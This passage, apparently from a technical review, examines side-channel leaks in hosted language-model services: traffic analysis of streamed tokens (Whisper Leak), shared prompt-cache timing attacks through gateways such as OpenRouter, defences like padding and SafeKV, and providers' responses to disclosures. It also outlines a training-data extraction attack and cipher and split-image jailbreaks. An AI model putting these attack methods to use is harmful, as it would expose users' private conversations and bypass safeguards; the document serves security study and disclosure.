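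Weiss and colleagues report in their abstract that they accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, but those rates are for the opening segment, roughly a sentence. For whole responses, the rates were about 9% and 38%. They counted a guess as successful if its similarity score passed a threshold they chose subjectively. A guess that alcohol harms "sleep patterns" passed, although the real answer was about "liver function". On subjects outside the training data, the success rate for opening segments fell from 53% to 28%.

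The attack also worked on live traffic, with success rates of 38% for ChatGPT in a browser and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot. The rate was only 18% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check a guess against the real text.

### How padding hides a token's length

The researchers contacted the affected companies around 1 February 2024. Most acknowledged the flaw and patched their systems within a month, and the researchers tested the defences for them. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bounties. Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to six weeks of messages. The researchers went public on 14 March.

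Cloudflare runs AI models for its customers and operates a gateway to other companies' models. It announced its fix in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. In its example of an unpadded answer about Portugal, the packet for "Port" is 95 bytes and the packet for "ug" is 93. The wrapping around each token therefore takes 91 bytes, so the nine characters of " southern" would make a 100-byte packet. Random padding changes all three sizes. The amounts below are illustrative and leave out the few bytes that label the padding.

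| Token | Characters | Packet without padding | Random padding | Packet with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Port" | 4 | 95 bytes | 10 bytes | 105 bytes |
| "ug" | 2 | 93 bytes | 29 bytes | 122 bytes |
| " southern" | 9 | 100 bytes | 2 bytes | 102 bytes |

Without padding, the eavesdropper subtracts 91 bytes from each packet's size and gets the token lengths 4, 2 and 9. With padding, the shortest of these tokens has the longest packet, and a packet of 105 bytes could contain a token of any length up to 14. Cloudflare put the padding in an extra field that customers' programs can ignore, so customers didn't have to rewrite their code. It also pads other providers' answers that pass through its gateway.

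Padding doesn't hide the number of packets or the time between them. It also hides the length of a whole answer less well than the length of a single token, because the random additions partly average out. If the padding varies evenly between 0 and 40 characters, the typical error in estimating one token's length is about 12 characters, more than twice the length of an average token. For an answer of 400 tokens, or about 1,800 characters, the typical error in estimating the total length is about 240 characters, or 13%.

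### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether an eavesdropper could tell that a conversation was about a chosen subject without recovering any of its text. This second attack requires only that answers on the subject produce similar traffic, so it needs less information than the first and can work even when the provider groups tokens or disguises their lengths.

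The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of the question, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models hosted by 11 companies. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the encrypted replies. To stop the providers' caches from affecting the timings, they inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical. Collecting the data for one model took about a week on a rented machine, the researchers said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025).

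The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and times: decision trees, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, and a small language model retrained to treat sizes and times as words. They trained on 80 versions of the question and tested on the other 20, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising the wording.

McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the subject, and recall is the share of conversations on the subject that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (They write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but their table lists only 12.) Packet sizes alone were usually enough, while classifiers that used only the timing averaged about 70%.

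### Why a rare topic is harder to find

These scores come from data in which almost half of the conversations were about money laundering. In real traffic, such conversations might be one in 10,000. Let r be the recall and f the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the subject,

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

If about one conversation in 10,000 is on the subject, and a classifier catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 99 of every 100 conversations it flags will be on something else. A government could not learn much from such flags. To be useful, the classifier has to make almost no false alarms, even if it misses most of the conversations it is looking for.

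McDonald and Bar Or estimated their classifiers' precision at this ratio. The results for six of the models show how much a few points in the overall score can matter.

| Model and host | Overall score | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
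| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6 |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 55 |

For 17 models, the estimated precision was 100% at a recall of 20%. At that level, an eavesdropper would find one in five of the conversations on the subject with no false alarms.

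The estimates rest on too few unrelated conversations to establish this. The formula gives the 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini if the test contained about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, and the classifier wrongly flagged one of them. With no mistakes, the result would have been 100%. But a classifier that makes no mistakes in 2,340 attempts could still have a true error rate of 1 in 800, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 13 false alarms for every conversation on the subject. Microsoft's blog post on the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the estimates as projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data.

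The test was also easier than real surveillance because all 100 versions ask nearly the same question, which makes the answers more alike than answers about a broad subject such as political protest would be. On the other hand, the classifiers improved steadily with more data in a larger test of 121,111 GPT-4o conversations. An eavesdropper could also watch one person for weeks and wait for several flags, which would remove many false alarms.

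A repair doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Bar Or noted on the podcast that an eavesdropper could save traffic now and train a classifier later. The eavesdropper would also have to collect training examples from the same model before the repair. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack. This is weak reassurance, because recording traffic leaves no trace that a provider or user could find.

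### How 28 providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and report notifying 28. They also tested 28 models, but only 11 companies hosted those models. The researchers thank Meta, which hosted none of the models, for its collaboration, so they did contact companies beyond the 11.

OpenAI and xAI made changes in August 2025, and Mistral followed in September. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate and changed its Azure service in October. The researchers waited until November to publish, about five months after the first notices instead of the customary 90 days, to give willing companies time to act.

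Other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or don't name either group. They describe the reasons for declining only as "various rationales", and add that some companies weighed the risks and benefits differently. The list of companies that acted omits seven whose services they tested: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Google could reasonably have argued that it already sent tokens in large groups and that the attack worked poorly on its models. DeepSeek and Groq could not have made the same case, because their models were among the easiest to attack.

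Leaving out the companies' names spares them embarrassment but makes it harder for customers to compare them. The results still show which models were vulnerable before the changes, and the researchers published their code, so a technically skilled customer could use it to test a provider. An attacker could also use it against a provider that had made no changes.

OpenAI patched its systems in 2024 after the first attack, yet attacks on its API models still scored between 97% and 99% in the 2025 tests. In *NetEcho*, a study of defences in use, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI padded the packets of its web chatbot but not those of its API, which explains the high scores. The study appeared after OpenAI changed the API in August but doesn't mention the change, so the researchers probably examined the traffic earlier.

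### Padding, grouping and dummy packets compared

OpenAI's change adds a field named "obfuscation" to each streamed message and fills it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this for Azure, and Mistral added a similar field. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of padding on Azure. They also altered recorded traffic to simulate two other defences, grouping five tokens in each message and inserting dummy packets at random times. The results are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because the defences protected it least.

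| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little extra traffic |
| Groups of five tokens (OpenAI, simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, slightly later steps |
| Dummy packets (OpenAI, simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic, but no delay |

In all three cases the classifier still did far better than chance. McDonald and Bar Or think that timing and the overall pattern of sizes explain what remained after padding. They still judge that padding weakens the attack enough that it is probably no longer a practical risk. Microsoft reached the same conclusion about its own service.

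That may be right, but the published figures don't prove it. The researchers don't report the precision at one in 10,000 for padded traffic, which is the figure that matters for surveillance. In their earlier test of the same model on Azure, without padding, the classifier scored 93.4%, almost the same as the padded score in the later test, and still found 5% of the target conversations without a false alarm. The two tests may have used different mixes of questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large between two tests of one model suggests caution about an improvement of 4.6 points.

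Grouping worked better on most other models, and groups of five or more removed most of the risk. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the first token in a group of five waits less than a tenth of a second for the others. Grouping also reduces traffic, because five tokens share one wrapping. But results varied between providers. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, but the classifier could still find 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm.

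Dummy packets gave even less consistent protection. When the classifier used only sizes, they cut its score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but had no effect for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Padding every packet to the same size and sending packets at a constant rate would protect better than any of the three, but would use much more bandwidth and add much more delay.

### When an app undoes the provider's padding

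Many people use a model through an app that another company built on the API. A medical chatbot, for example, sends the patient's question from its own server to the provider. The provider's padding protects the answer on its way back to that server. The app then sends the text to the patient's phone, usually one token at a time and without padding, and this is the only part of the traffic that somebody on the patient's wifi can see.

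Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large providers run themselves. Popular software for building chat pages doesn't support padding, so most app developers would have to write it themselves. The team then measured how often a classifier could pick the right topic out of ten for medical and legal questions, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

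| Service | What the eavesdropper can measure | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Length of each token | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o API | Combined length of about two tokens | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on the GPT API | Length of each token | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on a padded model (simulated) | Length of each token | 91.6% | 89.6% |

The API's grouping made the eavesdropper's task harder, but the chatbot built on the API removed most of that protection. The experiment favoured the eavesdropper because the medical prompts followed a fixed format and asked the model to choose from a given list of diseases. The eavesdropper also knew which app the person was using and could send it practice questions. These conditions are realistic for a specialised app, but less so for a general assistant.

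The team then reconstructed whole conversations, using the eavesdropper's practice questions as a library, and reports recovering an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. The team counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original's, which is a loose standard, as the alcohol example shows.

### Leaks that padding was not designed to stop

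Some of the leakage comes from speculative decoding, which providers use to make models faster. The system guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all at once. It accepts more guesses when the text is predictable, so tokens arrive in bursts whose size depends on what the model is writing. Padding each message doesn't hide the number of messages in a burst.

Zhang and colleagues identified 73.3% of the medical topics in conversations with DeepSeek's chatbot from the number of tokens in each burst, without using token lengths. The same method did no better than guessing on the GPT-4o API. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), a round-up of research abstracts, includes a study of several speculative decoding methods. With the model's randomness set to the normal level of 1.0, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the method, compared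 with 2% by chance. The researchers propose padding messages and sending all the tokens from one step in a single message.

In the newest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models. A classifier placed prompts in one of six categories, such as mathematics or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. It identified which of the ten models was answering 97.7% of the time. The team ran the models on its own server without padding, so the results do not show whether the providers' repairs have held. Every prompt also belonged to one of the six categories, so the classifier never had to handle other topics. The data included only ten different prompts per category, and the result may not extend to the wider range of questions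 people ask.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded groups of AI agents working together, all running the same small model. From the traffic between the agents and the model, a classifier identified with up to 90.7% accuracy which of ten kinds of task the agents were doing. It still worked when given only one agent's traffic. Agents make many requests in a characteristic order, so hiding the length of each token would leave much of that pattern visible.

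Among these studies, only Microsoft's own check on Azure tested padding that a major provider had added in response to Whisper Leak. A stronger test would repeat the whole experiment on the padded services, with far more unrelated conversations and classifiers trained on padded traffic. Anyone with an account could run this test, because the eavesdropper's method needs only ordinary answers from the provider.

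### What customers can change themselves

Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a VPN and choose providers that have added protection. A VPN hides the traffic from the local wifi, but the VPN's operator can still see packet sizes and times.

Customers can also turn streaming off, so that the whole answer arrives at once. This hides the sequence of token lengths, but an eavesdropper can still see the total size and the waiting time, which can reveal the answer when only a few are possible. For example, a company might use a model to label each email "complaint" or "other". "Complaint" is four characters longer, so an eavesdropper could tell the label from the size of the encrypted reply if the rest of the message always has the same length. The company could prevent this itself by choosing two labels with the same number of characters and tokens.

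## Audits: shared prompt caches before and after disclosure

Padding protects a conversation from eavesdroppers on the network, but a shared prompt cache can still expose one customer's prompts to another. The attacker needs only an account with the same service and a guess at what the other customer sent. Researchers audited 17 providers for this leak in 2024, and at least five made changes afterwards. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found the same leak in services reached through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models through one API.

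### How a cached opening speeds up a reply

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. For each token it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In most language models these numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the provider can store the keys and values for those tokens after the first request and reuse them for the second. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, because the numbers for every later token depend on it. A company that uses a model to sort email therefore benefits from the cache if its instructions come first in each prompt, but gains almost nothing if the date and time come first.

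*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), a later audit of the leak, cites speed-ups of 1.5 to 10 times on graphics processors from this reuse. When Fahey wrote, OpenAI discounted cached tokens by 90% for its newest models. Providers usually cache only long prompt openings. OpenRouter's documentation page *Prompt Caching* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's models and between 1,024 and 4,096 for most Claude models. Claude cache entries expire after five minutes unless the customer pays to keep them for an hour.

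The privacy risk depends on who can reuse a cached prompt prefix. If each user has a separate cache, people can detect only their own earlier requests. If an organisation shares a cache, an employee could discover that a colleague had recently sent a particular document. If all customers share a cache, any customer can test for prompts sent by any other customer.

Suppose a law firm's program puts a confidential merger agreement at the start of each request, and a rival has obtained a copy. The rival sends the same text from its own account. If the reply starts unusually quickly, somebody who shares the cache sent that text within the last few minutes. The rival then knows that the document is genuine and in use, but not who sent it, although a cache with few customers would narrow the possibilities. The test fails if the copy has a wrong word near the beginning.

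The difference in speed between cached and uncached prompts isn't always easy to see. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured it on several open models and found a larger difference for bigger models and longer prompt openings. The difference shrank on faster hardware and almost disappeared on a busy server, where most of the delay came from waiting in the queue. An audit at a busy hour could therefore miss a shared cache.

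### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each provider, they collected two sets of response times. The first set came from new random prompts, which could not be in any cache. For the second set, one account sent a random prompt and a later request repeated its opening. The second set should be faster only if the provider caches prompts and the two requests share a cache. The researchers sent the later request from the same account, a colleague's account or an unrelated organisation to find out how widely each provider shared its cache.

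Each set contained 250 measurements. The researchers compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over t of |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

F₁(t) is the share of replies in the first set that started within t seconds, and F₂(t) is the same share for the second set. The test suits network delays, where a few replies always take far longer than the rest, because it doesn't assume that the times follow a bell curve. The p-value is the probability of a gap D at least this large if the cache made no difference. For two sets of 250 replies, it is roughly 2e^(−250D²).

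Gu's team reported a cache only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. This requires a D of about 0.28. For example, if 10% of the replies to new prompts started within 0.3 seconds, about 38% of the replies to repeated openings would have to start that quickly. The strict threshold makes it very unlikely that random delays would lead the team to accuse a provider wrongly, but the audit could miss a cache that sped up only a small share of requests.

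The team detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, still uses these figures. It adds that Song and colleagues also reported cache sharing at several commercial services.

Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search for texts with similar meanings. The audit also found that one of OpenAI's embedding models answered faster when only the opening of a text matched an earlier one, so it was probably decoder-only, meaning that it reads from left to right as chat models do. If it read in both directions, as some embedding models do, its computations for an early word would depend on the words after it, and OpenAI couldn't reuse them when the ending changed. OpenAI had not made public that the model was decoder-only.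 Giving each customer a separate cache would not close this leak, because customers could still time their own repeated openings.

Gu's team did not manage to recover whole prompts from live services. One obstacle is that testing a guess caches it, so a second attempt is fast whether or not anyone else sent the text. Attacks on researchers' own servers have gone further. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists two that recovered prompts with success rates of 89% or more, using about 110 to 310 requests per token. On commercial services, other customers' traffic, changing routes and network delays make the signal harder to read.

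### What the providers changed

Gu's team reported its findings to the providers where it had detected caching and gave them 60 days before publication, a month less than usual. At least five providers made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and explaining the cache in their documentation. Ending the sharing removes the cause of the leak between unrelated customers. Documentation doesn't change the cache, but it helps customers decide what to put at the start of a prompt.

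By 2026 the large providers had all limited cache sharing, according to Pennas and colleagues. OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organisation and warns customers that others in the organisation may be able to observe timing differences. Anthropic also used to separate caches by organisation but now separates them by workspace, a subdivision that a customer can create for a team or project. Microsoft separates caches by subscription, Amazon by account and Google's cloud service by project. Requests within each boundary still share a cache, so a company that sends personnel files and marketing copy through one OpenAI organisation has a single cache for both.

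The same leak existed in vLLM, free software that many companies use to run models on their own machines. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2025-46570, so vLLM operators can look it up, which customers of a hosted service usually can't do for flaws in that service. vLLM's developers added an optional setting that keeps the caches of chosen groups of requests separate, but by default vLLM still shares its cache among all users of a server.

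### Testing again in 2025

Outsiders rarely retest a hosted service after a fix. Fahey came close to doing this between 12 November and 8 December 2025, testing one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three providers say in their documentation that they keep a separate cache for each organisation. Fahey also ran the same tests through OpenRouter.

By default, OpenRouter uses its own credentials, so the provider sees OpenRouter's customers as one very large organisation. Customers can instead supply keys from their own provider accounts, and the provider then sees them separately.

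Fahey collected 250 pairs of measurements for each combination of provider, route and accounts, using random prompts of 4,096 tokens. A simulated victim sent a prompt, and a second request repeated its first 95%. Fahey alternated these requests with new prompts so that changes in network speed would affect both sets equally. Fahey timed the replies and also checked the number of cached tokens, which some providers report for billing. If a customer sends a random text for the first time and the provider reports that most of it came from the cache, somebody else's request must have put it there.

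| Route, with two different accounts | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the provider | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |
| OpenRouter, using its credentials | Cached tokens in 100% of probes | Faster replies (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | Cached tokens in 4.8% of probes |
| OpenRouter, using customers' own keys | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |

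Cache sharing appeared only when OpenRouter used its own credentials. Customers who sent requests through OpenRouter with their own keys were not exposed, so OpenRouter's handling of requests can't explain the leak by itself.

The OpenAI result is weaker than the other two. Its rate was 4.8% (12 of 250 probes), well below the 50% that Fahey had set as the standard for detection. *CacheProbe* still counts it as a detection in its table, which seems reasonable because two random prompts of this length would never match by accident. But the low rate suggests that an attacker would usually miss.

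In the text, Fahey gives p-values between 0.13 and 0.69 for the direct tests with two accounts, but the table lists 0.0083 for Groq. The text is probably wrong, because the 0.13 belongs to an OpenAI test with a single account. Neither value comes near 10⁻⁸, but 0.0083 would count as a difference by the looser standards of many fields, and replies to repeated openings were faster on average. The better evidence that Groq keeps its customers' caches separate is that it reported cached tokens within one account but none across accounts.

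Timing was also an unreliable sign of caching. When one OpenAI account repeated its own prompt, OpenAI reported cached tokens, but the difference in response times was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In the direct test, Groq's cached replies were slower on average than its uncached ones. An audit that relied on timing alone would have missed OpenAI's cache, so the failure to detect sharing at Fireworks is less conclusive than it looks, because timing was almost the only evidence there.

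The study supports the view that the three providers keep their customers' prompt caches separate, but it covers only one model from each. The OpenAI model was gpt-4o-mini, which generates text, so Fahey did not recheck the embedding model from the 2024 audit.

### OpenRouter's reply and the 2026 tests

Fahey told OpenRouter about the findings on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation and received no answer. The paper came out in May 2026 with no fix announced.

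OpenRouter's documentation from the following month explains how the company sends each account's later requests to the same provider so that customers hit the cache more often, and where customers can find their count of cached tokens. It does not mention whether different customers share a cache, so a business reading it before choosing OpenRouter would not learn about the risk.

The leak remained that summer. For each test in *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) sent a new random text from one of their own accounts, then sent the same text from another. The first account then repeated the text to confirm that the cache was working, and the second sent an unrelated text to check that the reported count wasn't always positive. The second account read the first account's cache in all five trials with OpenRouter's credentials, but never with customers' own keys.

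The team then tested the most popular proprietary models on OpenRouter during one week in July and August. Of 28 models, 12 shared a cache between accounts on at least one route, and one did not on the route tested. Eleven gave unclear results, and the team did not test the other four. The 12 models with shared caches received about a third of the traffic to all 28. These results come from a single pair of accounts, and OpenRouter may route other customers differently, so they show that sharing was common but not how many people it affected.

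Other gateways have the same weakness as OpenRouter. Sun's team installed five open-source gateway programs, and none of them tied a customer to a particular provider credential by default. Three chose a credential separately for each request, so an operator who bought extra keys to separate customers would instead spread every customer's prompts across more caches. Independently run gateways also leaked, and the team withheld their names while disclosure continued.

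The researchers also tested three unnamed providers directly. Two kept customers' caches separate. At the third, two teams that sent the same conversation identifier appeared to share a cache, but the researchers did not vary the identifier to confirm the cause. Fixes may therefore vary between providers.

Attackers still have limited ability to read unknown text through a gateway, so the more practical danger is that they confirm a good guess. On one live service, Sun and colleagues recovered eight words they had planted from a second account, choosing each word from a list of four. This took 258 requests, including checks to rule out false positives. With a dictionary of 2,048 words, the same procedure would need about 98,000 requests, and the team found no stable way to extract arbitrary text.

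AI agents make guessing easier because their requests begin with long public instructions. Sun's team examined 17 published openings from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all exceeded 1,024 tokens. An attacker can copy the public part, which is long enough to cache, and has to guess only what follows.

### Defences that keep part of the speed

Separate caches lose the speed gained by sharing. In tests by Chu and colleagues, separating caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Delaying every cached reply until it looks uncached would be no better, because it would remove most of the cache's speed benefit and leave the reported token counts unchanged.

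Chu's team proposes SafeKV, which shares only text that it classifies as harmless. Every new entry starts as private. Pattern matching looks for items such as phone numbers and email addresses, then a small language model checks the rest, and the main model decides the few unclear cases. These checks run in the background, so customers don't wait for them, and an entry becomes available to others only after it passes. The system also monitors for suspicious reuse and can make an entry private again. The paper describes the trigger for this inconsistently, as an unusually high ratio of users to hits in one place and an unusually low ratio in another.

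CacheSolidarity tracks who reuses cached text and ignores what the text means. Suppose customer A sends a standard opening followed by a name, and the system records A as the owner of those entries. When customer B sends the same opening, the system lets B reuse it but marks it as shared. From then on, customers other than A can reuse the opening but not A's continuation, though B can still reuse its own. An attacker guessing names therefore gets one attempt before the system blocks access to A's continuation, or none if another customer has already sent the same opening.

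Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler division for gateways. The operator registers the public instructions that many customers send and shares the cache only for those. A label unique to each customer keeps the rest of the prompt separate. The team estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from real conversations, with public agent instructions placed before them.

| Defence | Measured cost | Cost with fully separate caches | What stays exposed |
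|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKV, on two large models | First token 12% and 34% later than with full sharing | 50% and 118% later | Sensitive text that the checks miss |
| CacheSolidarity | Usually within 5% to 10% of full sharing | Up to 30% less delay with CacheSolidarity than with separate caches | A correct first guess, and secrets in the first stored piece |
| Sharing only registered public text (modelled) | Processing cost 1.7% to 2.5% higher | 2.3 to 3.1 times as high | Private text that an operator registers as public |

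SafeKV stopped attackers from telling cached text from uncached text in more than 94% of test periods on average. CacheSolidarity reports that its own system protected 96.1% of prompts containing private details, while SafeKV, rebuilt from its published description, protected 97.0%. Most of the CacheSolidarity tests ran SafeKV's checking model on the same graphics processor as the main model, which slowed SafeKV down. When the checking model had its own processor, SafeKV's speed was much closer to CacheSolidarity's.

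These rates probably overstate the protection against a well-informed attacker. Pennas and colleagues measured attacks in which a language model guessed a missing name or number, and its first guess was right for about 3% of prompts. The rival has a copy of the merger agreement, so its first attempt would match the stored text exactly, and CacheSolidarity would let it through unless another customer had already reused the opening. SafeKV would help only if its checks flagged the agreement as sensitive, and they mainly detect personal information. Separate caches would stop the rival completely.

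CacheSolidarity also switches itself off when the server is so busy that cached and uncached replies take about the same time. This saves work without much risk if attackers can detect cached prompts only by timing replies. But if the provider also reports the number of cached tokens, attackers can read it even when the server is busy, so the provider would have to keep the protection on all the time or stop reporting the number.

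None of the designs protects a gateway's customers from one another unless the provider can tell those customers apart. If OpenRouter sends all its customers' requests under one credential, CacheSolidarity would record OpenRouter as the owner of every entry and treat one customer's attempt to read another's prompt as OpenRouter reusing its own.

### Who is responsible

Fahey calls this a gap in shared responsibility. The providers kept organisations separate and OpenRouter forwarded requests, as each had promised. The leak comes from combining these two arrangements, and none of the companies would notice it in ordinary testing of its own service.

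A gateway can't solve the problem just by opening more accounts. OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request, and Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation. OpenRouter reports 10 million users, so even an equal split among 100 workspaces would put 100,000 in each. When a gateway buys Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, caches are separated only by organisation.

The provider's cache still needs to enforce a customer label. vLLM has this feature, but none of the hosted providers that Sun's team measured offers it. OpenAI accepts a cache key with each request that influences routing. When Sun's team modified one gateway to derive this key from each customer's identity, sharing on a real OpenAI model fell from three of three trials to none. But OpenAI documents the key as a way to improve cache use and doesn't promise that it keeps customers apart, so a change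 in routing could bring the leak back.

Providers are therefore best placed to supply the repair, but the gateway has to use it correctly because only the gateway knows which customer sent a request. It must create labels that customers can't forge and keep them when it retries a request or switches providers. If one gateway buys from another, both must pass the label on, because Sun's team found that the second gateway could overwrite it and reopen the leak.

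The gateway has the contract with the customer, so whatever the provider does, it should also explain that its customers share a cache and recommend that they use their own keys for confidential work, as Fahey does. Customers who follow that advice give up some of the convenience and pricing that attracted them to the gateway.

Fahey's paper describes a report to OpenRouter but none to the three providers. That was a natural choice because the providers' separation had passed the tests. But OpenRouter could not have created an enforced label alone, so anyone who finds this kind of flaw should report it to both the router and the providers.

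## Case reports: how providers responded to researchers

OpenRouter acknowledged the report about its shared cache, asked to see the code and then stopped replying. Most of what outsiders know about how companies treat people who report flaws comes from accounts like this one, often a few paragraphs near the end of a paper. Many concern unwanted model behaviour, which the large providers mostly exclude from their security bounties, so the researchers had to report it outside those programmes.

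### ChatGPT's training data

On 30 August 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They had found that ChatGPT, when prompted to repeat a single word forever, eventually wrote other text, some of which matched its training data word for word. For about $200 in API charges, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. They confirmed the passages by matching them against a large collection of web text, so the count excludes anything the model had memorised that was not in that collection.

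The team discussed the attack with OpenAI and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. In early December, people who asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever got a warning that the content might break OpenAI's rules. The block had little effect on customers, because few of them need that request.

Nasr and colleagues had already explained why a block of this sort would not fix the underlying flaw. They distinguished an exploit, which is one way of triggering a flaw, from the vulnerability that makes the exploit possible. Here the exploit was the repeated word, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorised parts of its training data. Its later training as a chatbot hid this memorisation but did not remove it. A provider can stop the exploit by filtering requests or answers, but removing the vulnerability would require training a new model that memorises less, for example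 by first deleting duplicate passages from the data.

In January 2024, two Dropbox engineers, Breitenbach and Wood, found that OpenAI's filter caught requests to repeat a single token but missed repeated phrases of several tokens. Those phrases still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 start producing other text, and OpenAI extended the block after they contacted the company. Nasr's team later added a second method that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo part of the chatbot training. It needed no repetition, so a filter on repeated words could not stop it.

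OpenAI has since replaced these models, and the results don't show how much training text its current ones would leak. Blocking the request was a sensible first step because it took days, while retraining takes months. But the block was a mitigation, and a user who saw only the warning could easily have mistaken it for a fix.

### Two jailbreak reports from 2026

A jailbreak usually can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes what happened after one jailbreak, which hides harmful requests in a letter cipher, was reported to three companies, each through a different channel.

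Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful feedback. Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks, but only from researchers it has invited, and Rivasseau found no other place to report one. Rivasseau then wrote to Anthropic researchers whose addresses appeared on their papers. One answered, received a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams.

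OpenAI was more responsive than Google. Rivasseau filled in OpenAI's web form on 20 May and had replies within days. Support staff accepted a transcript and a detailed explanation, thanked Rivasseau and sent the findings to the responsible teams. Rivasseau also sent Google two reports with screenshots on 20 May, using the reporting function inside Gemini, but Google did not reply.

The reporting channels explain some of the difference. Google's in-product reporting is a reasonable way to collect thousands of examples for retraining, but it works badly for a researcher who has one important finding and wants to agree on a publication date. Rivasseau's account does not show whether Google's staff read the reports.

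Two of the companies' models did change soon afterwards. By 5 June, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less detailed answers to the attack. But Rivasseau's main results rest on five attempts per model, and a company can change a preview model for many reasons. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model to return an error when a customer tries to turn reasoning off. Rivasseau had recommended compulsory reasoning as the easiest defence and hoped, but did not claim, that the report had played some part. Coincidence seems more likely, because the detailed report reached Anthropic at most a few weeks before the release and Rivasseau notes that there was already a trend towards compulsory reasoning.

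In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, Rashid and Dasu (2026) tested an attack that splits a harmful picture across several images. They reported it to OpenAI and Google through the companies' official disclosure channels, offering full technical details, their results and a proposed defence. They suggested an embargo of about 90 days, ending when a conference published its proceedings, and said they would adjust the date if either company asked. When they last revised the paper, they were still waiting for both companies to respond.

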